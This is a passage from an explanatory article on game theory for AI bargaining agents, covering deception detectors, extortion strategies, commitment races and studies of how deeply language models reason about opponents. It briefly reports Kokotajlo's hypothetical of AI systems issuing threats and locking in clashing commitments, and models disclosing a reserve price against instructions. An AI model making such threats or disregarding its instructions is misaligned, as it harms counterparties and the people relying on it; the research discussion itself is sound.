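The most tolerant check misses the deception altogether, because the deceiver has already paid 0.6 by round 4. A cut-off of 1.0 forces an informed deceiver to pay 0.5 more but costs the receiver 0.27 with an honest sender. If p is the share of deceivers among the senders, this check is worthwhile when

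0.5p > 0.27(1 − p),

or when more than about 35% of senders are deceivers. With a cut-off of 1.6, the share has to exceed 52%. If the deceivers don't know about the check, it lowers the receiver's earnings at both of these cut-offs, since the receiver gives up the last eight payments and deters nobody.

With a cut-off of 1.0, the informed deceiver still keeps 10.1 of the 12 units, so the reply by Alon and colleagues holds in this example, but the protection is small. Checking after every round would force the deceiver to give up more, about 4.6 units in total, to stay above the tenth percentile until the end. However, an honest sender would then also have 12 chances to fail the check.

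False alarms were common in the full simulation for this reason. Even with δ and ω at 0.1, the receiver wrongly punished a random sender in somewhat less than half of the games, and in nearly all of them with strict settings. Alon and colleagues describe the detector as overly aggressive.

They also point out that a developer adjusting the detector can estimate its false-alarm rate in advance, because the agent can simulate the types it knows. The developer can't estimate in the same way how much deception the detector will miss, because the agent has no model of the deceiver.

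### Other causes of an alarm

An alarm means the opponent doesn't fit the agent's model, and deception is only one possible reason. The agent may have started with wrong assumptions about what ordinary opponents want, or the opponent may be erratic. Alon and colleagues note that a shallow agent with an oversensitive detector can behave much like a paranoid person, even though the agent isn't overmentalising. Under strict nesting, an opponent that reasons less deeply than expected can also set off the alarm, unless the developer adds the lower levels to the list.

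An unusually generous partner can also trigger an alarm, because the earnings test has an upper limit. Removing that limit would halve the share of simulated games that fall outside the range in any one round. But Alon and colleagues warn that generosity may be the start of a longer deception that ends in betrayal. A supplier could fill ten small orders perfectly and then keep the deposit on a large one. Neither test would detect anything until the money was gone, so the agent would also need to limit how much it risks in a single deal.

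The permanence of the punishment makes several of these problems worse. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the pass-or-fail result with a degree of confidence, which would allow a milder response to a weak alarm. If the players could talk, a warning might be enough. An agent could also respond by reasoning one level deeper, using the extra computation only when its current model had failed. Alon and colleagues caution that this could become a computationally demanding arms race.

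### What a language-model agent would need

Alon and colleagues propose a similar detector for language models, but they did not test it on any. To protect people from manipulation, it would compare a model's output with what would be expected from the context. If someone used the model to manipulate others, the operator could block that person's access.

The developer of a language-model bargaining agent would first have to list the ordinary types of counterparty and specify how to simulate each one's next move from the negotiation so far. With three types and 200 sequences per type, a 12-round negotiation requires 7,200 simulated offers, even if both tests use the same ones. If each offer takes one model call at a tenth of a cent, the detector costs $7.20 per negotiation. That is reasonable for a large contract but not for a box of printer paper. Simple pricing formulas would be cheaper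 than model calls, but they would cause false alarms if they described honest suppliers badly.

The developer would also have to decide what to test. The gzip result would reflect stock phrases and polite repetition as well as strategy if the test used the full text of the messages, so extracting the prices, quantities and delivery dates and testing those would make more sense. The earnings test needs a value for each possible deal, including deals with a late delivery or a longer warranty, and enough rounds to compare. A single purchase provides little history to test.

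Finally, the fallback would not be a credible threat if a counterparty could talk the agent out of it with an apology or a plausible excuse. A rule outside the language model could enforce the fallback, for example by blocking further offers to the supplier until a person has reviewed the case. The agent would also need a reliable way to identify its counterparties, since a supplier that can return under a new name has little to fear from a permanent refusal to trade.

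## Extortion and commitment: when predicting the other side leads to concessions

Agents in the ultimatum simulations lost money because they misread the other side, but an agent can also lose by predicting the other side correctly. Suppose two agents divide 10 units in what economists call the Nash demand game. Each demands a whole number of units, and both get what they demanded if the demands total 10 or less. Otherwise both get nothing. One agent's program always demands 9. The other agent predicts this perfectly, so its best response is to demand 1.

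An agent with no model of its counterparty might demand 5. Against the stubborn program, both sides would then get nothing, so a predictor does better in this one encounter. But the stubborn program earns 9 only because predictors give way to it. If a share p of its counterparties are predictors and the rest always demand 5, demanding 9 earns 9p on average. Demanding 5 earns 5 from both kinds, since a predictor that expects a demand of 5 also demands 5. Demanding 9 therefore earns more when p is above 5/9, or about 56%. A developer who expects a larger share of predictors than that has a reason to write a stubborn program.

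The earlier test for exploitation misses this loss because the predictor already has a correct model of its counterparty. The predictor loses because it always gives the best response, and others can count on that. A better test for this case compares the predictor's result with what it would have got if the other side had expected it to refuse.

### An extortionate strategy in the prisoner's dilemma

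A less obvious kind of demand is possible in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can force a fixed relation between the two players' long-run average scores, whatever the other does. An extortionate strategy enforces

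s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P),

where s_X is the extortioner's average score, s_Y is the victim's, P is the payoff for mutual defection and χ is the extortion factor. With χ = 3, the extortioner's gain above 1 point per round is always three times the victim's.

The extortioner only has to remember the last round. The right-hand column of the table gives one of Press and Dyson's strategies for χ = 3.

| Last round | Extortioner's gain above 1, minus three times the victim's | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
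|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1/2 |
| Only the victim cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 |

Press and Dyson prove the result with determinants, but the table shows why it holds. If the extortioner has just cooperated, its chance of cooperating again is 1 − 4/26 if the victim also cooperated and 1 − 13/26 if the victim defected. If the extortioner has just defected, the corresponding chances are 7/26 and 0. The middle column divided by 26 is therefore the expected change in its cooperation from one round to the next. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because its cooperation rate can't keep rising or falling. So the middle column must also average zero, which gives the formula. The victim's choices affect how often each row occurs, but they can't change this average.

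If the victim always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 of 11 rounds and defects in the other 4. The next table is based on the same strategy.

| Victim cooperates | Victim's average score | Extortioner's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| In half the rounds, at random | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always | 1.91 | 3.73 |

The victim earns most by cooperating in every round, but it still gets less than the 3 that two ordinary cooperators would each get. The extortioner can't raise χ indefinitely, because as χ grows, the victim's best score approaches 1 and its reason to cooperate disappears. With χ = 1 the demand is fair, and tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, is one such strategy. Press and Dyson also prove that a longer memory doesn't help the victim against an opponent that remembers only one round.

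### Giving in and refusing

Press and Dyson distinguish between two kinds of victim. An "evolutionary" player adjusts its strategy in whatever direction raises its own score and has no model of the extortioner. In simulations with χ = 5, such a player changed its strategy in small steps and ended up at the extortioner's best outcome, scoring 1.59 points per round to the extortioner's 3.94. Press and Dyson haven't proved that this always happens, but they found no exception in a large number of runs. The extortioner doesn't need to adjust its own strategy while the other player adapts.

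The other kind of victim has a theory of mind, which here means that it believes the extortioner might change its strategy in response. It can stop cooperating, which lowers both players' payoffs, in the hope of a better offer. Press and Dyson argue that this turns the prisoner's dilemma into an ultimatum game. However, refusing achieves nothing if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and stopped watching the results. A perfect predictor would know this and cooperate fully, just as the simple learner does. So modeling the extortioner helps the victim only if the extortioner might still respond.

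Suppose the game lasts 60 rounds and the victim defects for the first ten, losing about 0.91 points per round, or 9.1 in total. If the extortioner then switches to fair cooperation, the victim gains 1.09 points in each of the remaining 50 rounds, or about 54.5 in total. Refusing is therefore worthwhile if the extortioner has more than a one-in-six chance of giving in, ignoring the few rounds it takes for play to settle.

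When the extortioner is software, the victim also has to consider its developer. Even if the program ignores refusals, the developer may change its strategy next month after seeing that it earns little. Refusing can therefore help a purchasing agent that will deal with the same supplier again, but not one making a single purchase.

### How people responded to extortion

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested these strategies on 60 volunteers from a first-year biology course. Each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, without knowing how long the game would last or what kind of opponent they had. Two programs were extortionate, with factors of 3 and 1.5. The other two were generous, meaning they also tied the players' scores together but let the human earn at least as much as the program.

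The extortioners outscored their human opponents but earned less than the generous programs. The strong extortioner averaged 19.2 euro cents per round and the mild one 20.8, while the generous programs averaged 23.5 and 23.7. Participants cooperated in 34% of rounds with an extortioner and 68% of rounds with a generous program. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing an extortioner never cooperated.

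Refusing cost the participants money. Against the strong extortioner, cooperating 10% less often cost a participant 1.1 cents per round and the program 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues think it unlikely that a lack of time to learn that cooperation paid fully explains the refusals, since the generous programs were equally complex and offered similar incentives. More than half of the participants also said they cared about equality.

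But the extortioners, unlike the other programs, also opened with a defection and never cooperated after a round in which both sides had defected, so a participant had to cooperate first each time. Participants cooperated 81% of the time after the other side had cooperated and 22% of the time otherwise. Some of the apparent punishment may therefore have come from a habit of reciprocating, which works against extortion even if the person doesn't notice it.

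A later experiment found that this protection has limits. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. Once people had learned the game, they cooperated about equally with both kinds of program. By the end, more than half of the extortioners averaged more than mutual cooperation would have earned them. This fits Press and Dyson's argument, because someone who knows that the opponent is a program has less reason to expect that refusing to give in will change anything. An AI agent that deals with other software will often know from the start that its opponent is a program.

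People also try to extort each other. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (*Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, 2021) found that people succeeded only in games where extortion can be part of a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In other games, their attempts just made cooperation break down.

### The race to commit first

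If agents give in to commitments they foresee, each has a reason to commit before the other does. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, makes this argument about agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats themselves unless they care enough about their reputation. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins if the other driver can still swerve.

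"First" here refers to the order in which agents learn about each other, which may differ from the order in time. An agent that has worked out the other's commitment has to take it as given when choosing, and would have done better to commit before finding out. In the demand game, an agent can commit at once to demanding 9 of the 10 units, or it can think, predicting the other side's demand and responding to it. If two thinkers split the 10 units equally, the payoffs to the first agent are as follows.

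| | Other agent commits to 9 | Other agent thinks first |
|---|---|---|
| **Commits to 9** | 0 | 9 |
| **Thinks first** | 1 | 5 |

Committing earns more whenever fewer than 80% of the other agents commit, so if agents copy whichever strategy earns more, 80% of them would end up committing. Both agents would then commit in 64% of encounters and get nothing. The average payoff would be 1.8, compared with the 5 that thinkers get with each other.

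Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may fail to foresee this and choose better commitments, because the incentive to commit early discourages the thinking they would need to do so. Even well-meant commitments can clash. He imagines two AI systems that have each committed to punishing bullies but disagree about what bullying is. One treats any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain.

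The two standards can differ even in a simple case. Suppose agents A and B divide 10 units, but B can use no more than 6. The Nash solution gives each agent 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 6.25 and B 3.75, so that each gets 62.5% of the most it could use. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, A demands 6.25 and B demands 5. The demands add up to more than 10, so both agents get nothing, even though many economists would consider either standard fair.

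Another objection is that people rarely fight destructive battles over threats. Kokotajlo answers that software can commit more firmly than people because a developer, or the system itself, can alter the code. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against or have less reason to care about their reputation. He doesn't claim that disastrous commitments are the default outcome, and he says he isn't certain the problem is big. His argument mainly concerns very powerful systems. If an agent buying office supplies clashes with a seller, the usual result is a lost sale, and the agent can go to another seller.

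### Refusing by policy and committing on conditions

One reply is to refuse to reward threats, even when giving in would bring more in a given case. In the demand game, giving in to a demand of 9 brings 1, and refusing brings nothing. But if the policy leads a share r of would-be extortioners to demand 5 instead, the refuser earns 5r on average, which is better than giving in when r is above 20%. The other side has to know about the policy before it commits, and the policy has to be credible, like the earlier threat to stop trading after detected deception. Against a program whose demand is already fixed, refusing only loses the 1 that giving in would have brought.

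Always refusing demands that seem unfair also prevents deals between agents who sincerely disagree about fairness. An agent can lose fewer of these deals by refusing only often enough to make an excessive demand unprofitable. If B considers 5 fair and A demands 6.25, B can agree with a probability of 79%. A then expects 4.94 units, slightly less than the 5 it would get by accepting B's standard. A has no reason to exaggerate its claim, but if it sincerely considers 6.25 fair, they still make a deal about four times out of five. For a demand of 9, B would have to agree with a probability below 56%.

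In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can make extortion unprofitable without refusing outright. Press and Dyson show that a player can fix the other's long-run score at any level between 1 and 3. One way to fix it at 3 is to always cooperate after mutual cooperation, and to cooperate with probability 2/3 after being the only one to cooperate, 1/2 after being the only one to defect, and 1/3 after mutual defection. Against the extortioner with χ = 3, this agent gets 1.67 points per round instead of the 1.91 it would get by always cooperating, but the extortioner gets only 3, no more than it would get by cooperating. If both players use such a strategy, neither can gain by defecting. But the strategy does not protect the agent's own score. An opponent that always defects still gets 3, while the agent gets 0.5.

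Another reply is to make commitments conditional. An agent could commit to demanding 5 from any counterparty whose program also demands 5, and to refusing any counterparty that has committed to more. If the other developer can inspect this rule before writing a program, the best response is a program that visibly demands 5. Being easy to predict then helps both sides. A waiting period could make such commitments safer: each agent would announce its demand, but make it binding only after seeing the other's. However, both sides would have to accept the same rules and still agree on what is fair, and they might start a new race to decide last.

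### Why stubborn and shallow players survive

Agents that reason deeply don't necessarily replace the others. In the commitment race above, stubborn agents and agents that think first each do better when the other type is in the majority, so both remain. Researchers use evolutionary models to study whether agents with different depths of reasoning also coexist. These models start with a mixed population and let each type grow according to its score.

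In Stahl (1993), *Evolution of Smartn Players*, "dumb" players always choose the same action. Players at each higher level know how all the lower types behave and respond accordingly. In a game where repeated reasoning leaves only one sensible action, a dumb player who happens to choose that action earns as much as the smartest player. If there is any upper limit on smartness, dumb players as a group never die out. If smartness reduces a player's payoff by an amount that keeps rising with each level, the highest levels die out.

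The model repeats the same game, which favours fixed rules. Stahl expects simple players to survive in a variety of games if their rules distinguish between the games. *The Evolution of "Theory of Mind"* (2012), however, finds that players with a theory of mind have a sharp advantage in environments that keep changing.

Shallow players can also survive for a reason closer to the fixed-demand example. Mohlin (2012), in *Evolution of theories of mind*, found that players at lower levels coexist with deeper ones under plausible conditions. An earlier version, *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions* (2009), illustrates this with the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each name a whole number from 2 to 200. If the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one receives that number plus 2, and the other player receives it minus 2. If the numbers match, both players receive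 that number.

A type-1 player expects random choices and names 196. A type-2 player who recognises a type-1 opponent names 195 and gets 197, while the opponent gets 193. When two type-2 players recognise each other, Mohlin assumes they play the equilibrium, in which both name 2 and get 2. A type-1 player therefore does far better against a type-2 player than another type-2 player would. If these are the only two types, the population settles at about half of each. Mohlin calls this a commitment advantage, because the type-1 player's inability to undercut further also benefits the type-2 player.

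The shallow player has an advantage only if the deeper player can recognise it as shallow. When players can't see each other's types, only the deepest survive in this kind of game. The result also depends on what happens when two players of the same depth meet, since two deep players who could agree on 200 would have no such problem. Mohlin tried two other assumptions about these encounters and got similar results. He left out the effort of reasoning, and including it would favour the lower types further.

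*Evolution of a Theory of Mind* (Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues, 2024) also found that limited reasoning can evolve and flourish in the centipede game, in which players take turns either ending the game or continuing for a chance of a higher payoff. This happened if players sometimes made mistakes and the later gains were tempting enough. Too much foresight hurts players in this game, because those who reason backwards from the last move end it immediately and miss the higher payoffs.

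### Language models and stubborn opponents

Two recent studies have tested language models against fixed strategies, which lets us compare how different models respond to the same behaviour. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes a fixed Nash-demand strategy among its opponents. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) ran a prisoner's dilemma tournament between language models and classical strategies, with 20 runs for each pair. The models won more often, and by more points, as the number of rounds increased. But the extortioners in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment also outscored their opponents, yet earned less than the generous programs, so a developer should look at what a model earns rather than how often it wins.

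A model may concede because it has recognised that a demand is fixed, or because it is compliant. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) offers a way to tell these apart. It studies a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a fixed opponent. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, it estimates the probability the model assigns to the opponent always cooperating, and the probability that the model will defect. With an extortionate opponent, the same method could show whether a concession follows from a change in the model's belief.

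Studies of price negotiations suggest that whether a negotiator is compliant or stubborn often depends on the model. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) compared 13 language-model negotiators. Some took a firm position and held it, while others made concessions. "Accepters" drifted towards the other side's price in a friendly tone, and "refusers" accepted or rejected each offer without bargaining. The choice of model explained much more of the variation than the type of counterparty did. A stubborn counterparty would gain most from the accepters, and it could learn to recognise them over a few negotiations.

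*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found similar differences among older models. On an index of how firmly negotiators hold their position, people scored between 0.64 and 0.72, while GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008 as a buyer and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.74 as a seller. Some models also revealed their lowest acceptable price early, despite instructions not to. A counterparty that knows this price can name it and wait, without needing to model the agent.

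Rigid opponents can also leave both sides without a deal. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 reached far fewer agreements when greedy or adversarial agents took part. In the paper's own design, a fixed algorithm sets all the numbers and the language model only writes the messages. This makes it harder to talk the agent out of its price limit, but it also makes the agent rigid if the algorithm can't recognise a reasonable counteroffer.

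A developer can test for these problems by running the same negotiation against two scripted sellers, one that never lowers its price and one that lowers it after two refusals. An agent that accepts the opening price from both pays the second seller more than it had to. An agent that keeps refusing both loses every deal with the first seller, including those where the price is high but still worth paying.

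## How many levels language models can reason

In simulations, the programmer sets each agent's depth of reasoning, but researchers have to infer a language model's depth from its choices. This is difficult because in many games several depths lead to the same choice. In the item-division game from the first section, each level claims whatever the level below would leave, so all even levels make the same claim. A model that makes this claim may have thought two steps ahead or may not have thought ahead at all.

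Another problem with famous games is that their solutions may be in a model's training data. Zhang and Sarkar cite two 2026 studies that suggest this. In one, models did much worse on games with randomly generated payoffs than on well-known games. In the other, models kept playing the familiar strategy after a change in payoffs moved the equilibrium.

Earlier work didn't check for either problem consistently. *K-Level Reasoning* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, first posted in 2024) prompted models to reason recursively about their opponents in guessing, auction and negotiation games. Its negotiation game was a version of the item-division game, so it couldn't separate level 2 from level 0. Kader and Lee (2024) estimated that reasoning models used about three levels in a set of guessing games, while people used fewer than two. *CHBench* (2025), a benchmark of strategic reasoning, fits a mixture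 of up to four levels to each model's choices.

### A different action for every level

Zhang and Sarkar set a condition that a game must meet before it can measure depth. A game distinguishes levels up to K if

a(j) ≠ a(k) for all 0 ≤ j < k ≤ K,

where a(k) is again the action of a level-k player. With a limited range of whole numbers, the actions must repeat eventually, so every such game has a highest level it can measure. They adapted three known games and built a new one to meet this condition up to level 9 or 10.

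| Game | Rules | Actions from level 0 upwards |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | Ask for 50 to 70 and receive it, plus 24 for asking exactly 2 less than the other player, or 8 for exactly 1 less | 70, 68, 66, … 50 |
| All-pay auction | Bid 0 to 10 and pay the bid, win or lose. The higher bid wins 12, and a tie brings each player 6 | 0, 1, 2, … 10 |
| Nash demand | Demand 1 to 20 from a prize of 20. If the demands exceed 20, the lower bidder gets 80% of its demand and the other nothing | 20, 19, 18, … 11, 9 |
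| Ring 11–20 | Ask for 1 to 20 and receive it, plus 10 for asking exactly 3 less than the left neighbour and 3 for asking exactly 7 more than the right neighbour | 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13 |

The ring game has five players in a circle. A level-k player believes that both its neighbours are at level k − 1.

| Level | Expected request of both neighbours | Own request | Payoff if the belief is right |
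|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 20 | |
| 1 | 20 | 17 | 27 |
| 2 | 17 | 14 | 24 |
| 3 | 14 | 11 | 21 |
| 4 | 11 | 18 | 21 |

At level 4, undercutting the left neighbour again would mean asking for 8, which brings only 18. Asking for 20 brings 20, with no bonus. Asking for 18, 7 more than the right neighbour's 11, brings 21, so the sequence jumps up to 18.

The jump helps detect a shortcut. In the other three games, the action changes by the same amount at almost every level, so a model can work out one step and multiply. A model that did this in the ring game would continue with 8, 5 and 2, and be wrong from level 4 onwards.

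### When the model knows the opponent's level

The four models were Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro. Each played every game 20 times against each of ten opponents, from level 0 to level 9. The correct reply is one level above the opponent, so the models had to reason at depths 1 to 10.

When the prompt described the opponent's level, the models chose exactly the right action in 41% to 93% of trials, depending on the model and game, and were within one level of it in 81% to 100%. Qwen and DeepSeek were exactly right at least 83% of the time in every game. Gemma was nearly as good up to depth 8 but got worse at depths 9 and 10. Sonnet was exactly right in only 41% to 54% of trials, because beyond level 4 it usually stopped one level short.

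Zhang and Sarkar looked for the source of such errors by having another model, Claude Opus 4.8, extract the sequence of actions each model wrote down while reasoning. Sonnet worked out each best response correctly but took too few steps. This mistake can greatly reduce a player's payoff. Against a level-5 opponent in the modified 11–20 game, a player who stops one step short asks for 60, the same as the opponent, and receives 60. The correct request of 58 would bring 82, and even asking for 70 without thinking about the opponent would bring 70.

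Sonnet may have misread the descriptions of its opponents rather than reached a limit on its reasoning depth. The prompts describe opponents at levels 0 to 3 in ordinary words ("a basic strategic thinker") but name the level of deeper ones. Sonnet starts to fall short at about the point where the wording changes, and Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that their design can't separate the effects of wording and depth.

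The ring game suggests that the other three models worked through the levels. They were exactly right in 71% to 87% of trials, while a model that kept subtracting 3 would have been right at only three of the nine scored depths.

### When the model has to infer the level

In the second condition, the models got no description of the opponent and had to infer its level from 30 of its past actions, which they could look up. The opponent chose better-paying actions more often, and the precision λ, set to 1, 3 or 10, controlled how strongly it favored them. At λ = 10, a level-1 opponent in the modified 11–20 game asks for 68 about 96% of the time. At λ = 1, it does so only about 10% of the time, so 68 appears about three times in the 30 actions, and even a perfect statistician would often get the level wrong. The models did much worse at λ = 1 and λ = 3, and their stated beliefs no longer matched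 their actions.

The table shows the results with the clearest histories, at λ = 10. The last column gives the score of a hypothetical player that knows the opponent's exact probabilities and always picks the reply with the highest expected payoff. These scores are not in the paper but were calculated from its formula.

| Game | Level described, exactly right | Level inferred, exactly right | Level inferred, within one level | Payoff-maximising player, exactly right |
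|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 49–91% | 81–91% | 81–91% | 80% |
| Ring 11–20 | 41–87% | 55–66% | 56–71% | 44% |
| All-pay auction | 54–93% | 10–18% | 78–90% | 10% |
| Nash demand | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% | 0.5–6% | 0% |

Zhang and Sarkar conclude that having to infer an opponent's level reduces accuracy sharply and unevenly. But the last column follows the same pattern, so much of the drop may come from the scoring. The histories come from opponents that deviate from their level, but an action counts as correct only if it is the best reply to an opponent that never does.

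In the auction, for example, a level-1 opponent bids 1 about 67% of the time, 2 about 22% and 3 about 7%. Bidding 2 counts as correct and earns 7.4 on average, but bidding 3 earns 8.1 because it also beats bids of 2. For opponents at levels 1 to 8, the most profitable bid is always one above the bid counted as correct. This would explain why the models were rarely exactly right in the auction but usually within one level.

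The gap is larger in the Nash demand game. A level-1 opponent demands 19 about 41% of the time and usually slightly less the rest of the time. The "correct" demand of 18 earns 5.9 on average, while a more cautious demand of 15 earns 10.5. A model that recognised the opponent's level and allowed for its deviations would therefore get the same score as one that failed completely.

Another apparent failure may have the same cause. Against a level-9 opponent in the modified 11–20 game, the correct request is 50, but the models asked for 70 in 64 of 80 trials. Zhang and Sarkar describe this as falling back on the level-0 action even though the models had identified the opponent almost exactly. Against such an opponent, asking for 50 earns 68.3 on average, while asking for 70 guarantees 70.

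These results don't prove that the models calculated expected payoffs. In the ring game they were exactly right more often than the payoff-maximising player, so they must sometimes have replied to the opponent's most common action when another reply had a higher expected payoff. The models' stated beliefs are better evidence of how well they judged their opponents. At λ = 10, these beliefs closely matched the opponent's real level at most depths, so with a long, clear record the models could often work out how deeply an opponent reasoned.

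Zhang and Sarkar also looked for trials in which a model wrote that the opponent was reasoning about the model's own choice. All four models were exactly right more often in these trials than in the rest. Sonnet, for example, was right in 40% of them, against 19% of the others. The researchers credit explicit reasoning about the opponent, but clearer histories may have prompted both the statement and the right answer. Sonnet made such statements least often, in 6% of trials, yet its accuracy over trials with and without them works out at 21%, slightly higher than the other three models'. DeepSeek made them in 66% of trials, and its accuracy works out at about 18%.

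### Adjusting to an opponent during play

In a repeated game, a model can also learn from how its opponent reacts. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people, GPT-5 and an unspecified version of DeepSeek's chat model play rock-paper-scissors against programs at levels 0, 1 and 2. For the models, they renamed the moves J, Q and Z to avoid known biases towards particular moves. People played 40 rounds against each program, while each run of a model played 40 rounds against only one program.

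GPT-5 scored higher than people and DeepSeek against all three programs. Each time the opponent's level rose by one, DeepSeek's average score fell by 0.23 points per round and people's fell by 0.03, while GPT-5's rose by 0.06. Sohail and colleagues then used a statistical model of each player's moves to estimate how deeply it was reasoning. GPT-5 mostly reasoned one level above each of the three programs, as it should. DeepSeek and the people did so clearly only against level 0, and not at all reliably against level 2.

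These estimates are less certain than the scores. In almost half of the rounds, the statistical model couldn't assign a player a dominant belief about its opponent, and the players who appeared to adapt more accurately didn't score significantly higher. The study also doesn't show whether GPT-5 would notice if its opponent changed partway through a run, since it played against the same program throughout each one.

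In the second game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk, and an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that anticipated how its choices would influence the employee. Over 150 rounds, DeepSeek chose to shirk almost 99% of the time and GPT-4.1 95% of the time, so the program could easily predict them. On a scale from 0 to 1, DeepSeek earned 0.36 and GPT-4.1 earned 0.37, compared with 0.55 for people and 0.53 for GPT-5.

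Asking the models to predict the employer's move before choosing their own raised GPT-4.1 to 0.56 and DeepSeek to 0.50. The prompt doesn't mention levels, but it led both models to take the employer's moves into account. Better prediction can't fully explain the gains, because Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned more with the prompt even though its predictions were worse than chance. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped partly by making the models less repetitive.

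An agent can learn its opponent's depth of reasoning only from situations in which opponents of different depths would act differently. Mu and colleagues built an adaptive agent that estimates its partner's depth, or order, from the partner's moves. It learned nothing in the first four steps of their cooking game because the cooks hadn't yet got in each other's way. At step 5, both headed for the pot. An order-0 partner tried to move into the same space, while an order-1 partner waited. When the adaptive agent worked with a cook trained by reinforcement learning, one version of the agent gave order 0 an average weight of 55% and order 2 a weight of 36%, partly because partners of these two orders often act alike. A bargaining agent may have the same difficulty if it makes only offers that counterparties of every order would refuse.

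### Models that stay at one level

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, argues that a language model recognises the type of game, retrieves a level of reasoning that its training associates with that type, and stays at that level throughout the game. The study is a working draft by a single author and covers only the Qwen 2.5 family, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

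The main evidence comes from a public goods game. In each of ten rounds, four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so contributing one benefits the group but leaves the contributor 0.6 tokens worse off. In the human data that Teo used for comparison, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. The models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. When the prompt announced the final round, the largest model still contributed its usual amount in all but one of the settings, although the other players could no longer respond to a low contribution by giving less themselves.

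The largest model did respond to others when a prompt stated their average contribution. It gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token the others gave, close to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7. It also contributed more when the game had no fixed end. Teo concludes that the model can respond to a stated fact about the other players or the type of game, but doesn't revise its play over the rounds.

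The contributions don't measure depth of reasoning very well. A player who cares only about money does best to contribute nothing, whatever it believes about the others, so levels 1 and above all take the same action. The game therefore doesn't meet Zhang and Sarkar's condition. Each model also played with copies of itself, so it had fewer free riders to react to than people did in their groups.

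Teo's one-shot beauty contest has a similar problem. The largest model chose 44.4 at every temperature. That is less than one step of reasoning from the usual starting point of 50, but two steps from 100, the highest possible average, since two thirds of two thirds of 100 is 44.4. We can't tell from the number alone which starting point the model used, or whether it reasoned in steps at all.

The claim probably doesn't hold for all language models. GPT-5 adjusted its play in rock-paper-scissors, and Teo notes that larger models in another benchmark defected in the last round. But an agent built on a model that stays at one level would lose a good deal of money. If its opponents in the modified 11–20 game are equally likely to be at levels 0, 1 and 2, an agent that always plays at level 2 averages 74, because it asks for 66 and earns 90 against level 1 but only 66 against the others. An agent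 that recognises each opponent's level averages 90. An agent that doesn't reason about its opponents and always asks for 70 earns 70, so always reasoning at level 2 adds only 4, and recognising the opponent's level adds another 16.

### Depth or judgement?

Among current models, the ability to judge how deeply an opponent reasons seems rarer than the ability to reason deeply. All four of Zhang and Sarkar's models could follow a long chain of best responses when they knew where it should end, though some miscounted by one. Judging the opponent worked well with 30 fairly consistent actions, but much less well with noisy ones. In repeated play, GPT-5 could judge its opponents' depth, while DeepSeek's chat model largely failed to do so against the deeper programs. The very low scores in the auction and the Nash demand game are weak evidence of poor judgement, because good judgement could also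 have produced them.

Bargaining agents will often have worse evidence than these models had. A negotiation may last only five or six offers, and a counterparty's prices also depend on its costs, stock and deadlines. The agent would have to separate these influences from the counterparty's reasoning before it could judge how many levels deep that reasoning goes.

A developer could have a separate program estimate the counterparty's level from past negotiations and put the estimate in the prompt, since the models reason well from a described level. The program should also include how uncertain the estimate is. In the auction example, an agent told only "level 1" would bid 2 and miss the more profitable bid of 3.

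The newest models in these studies are the four that Zhang and Sarkar tested in 2026. Two of them have only about 30 billion parameters, and GPT-5 dates from August 2025. Zhang and Sarkar ran thousands of trials per model, but many shared the same prompt and game. Allowing for this typically made the margins of error for each model's overall accuracy about four times as wide. Their comparison between described and inferred opponents at least uses the same models in both conditions. But GPT-5 and DeepSeek differ in much more than their ability to judge an opponent, so the gap between their scores can't be attributed to that ability alone.

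## Whether language models turn knowledge of a counterparty into better terms

An agent that has judged its counterparty correctly still has to use that judgement to get better terms. If a seller's agent knows that the buyer badly wants fast delivery, it can offer fast delivery in return for a higher price. If it offers fast delivery without raising the price, its knowledge benefits the buyer.

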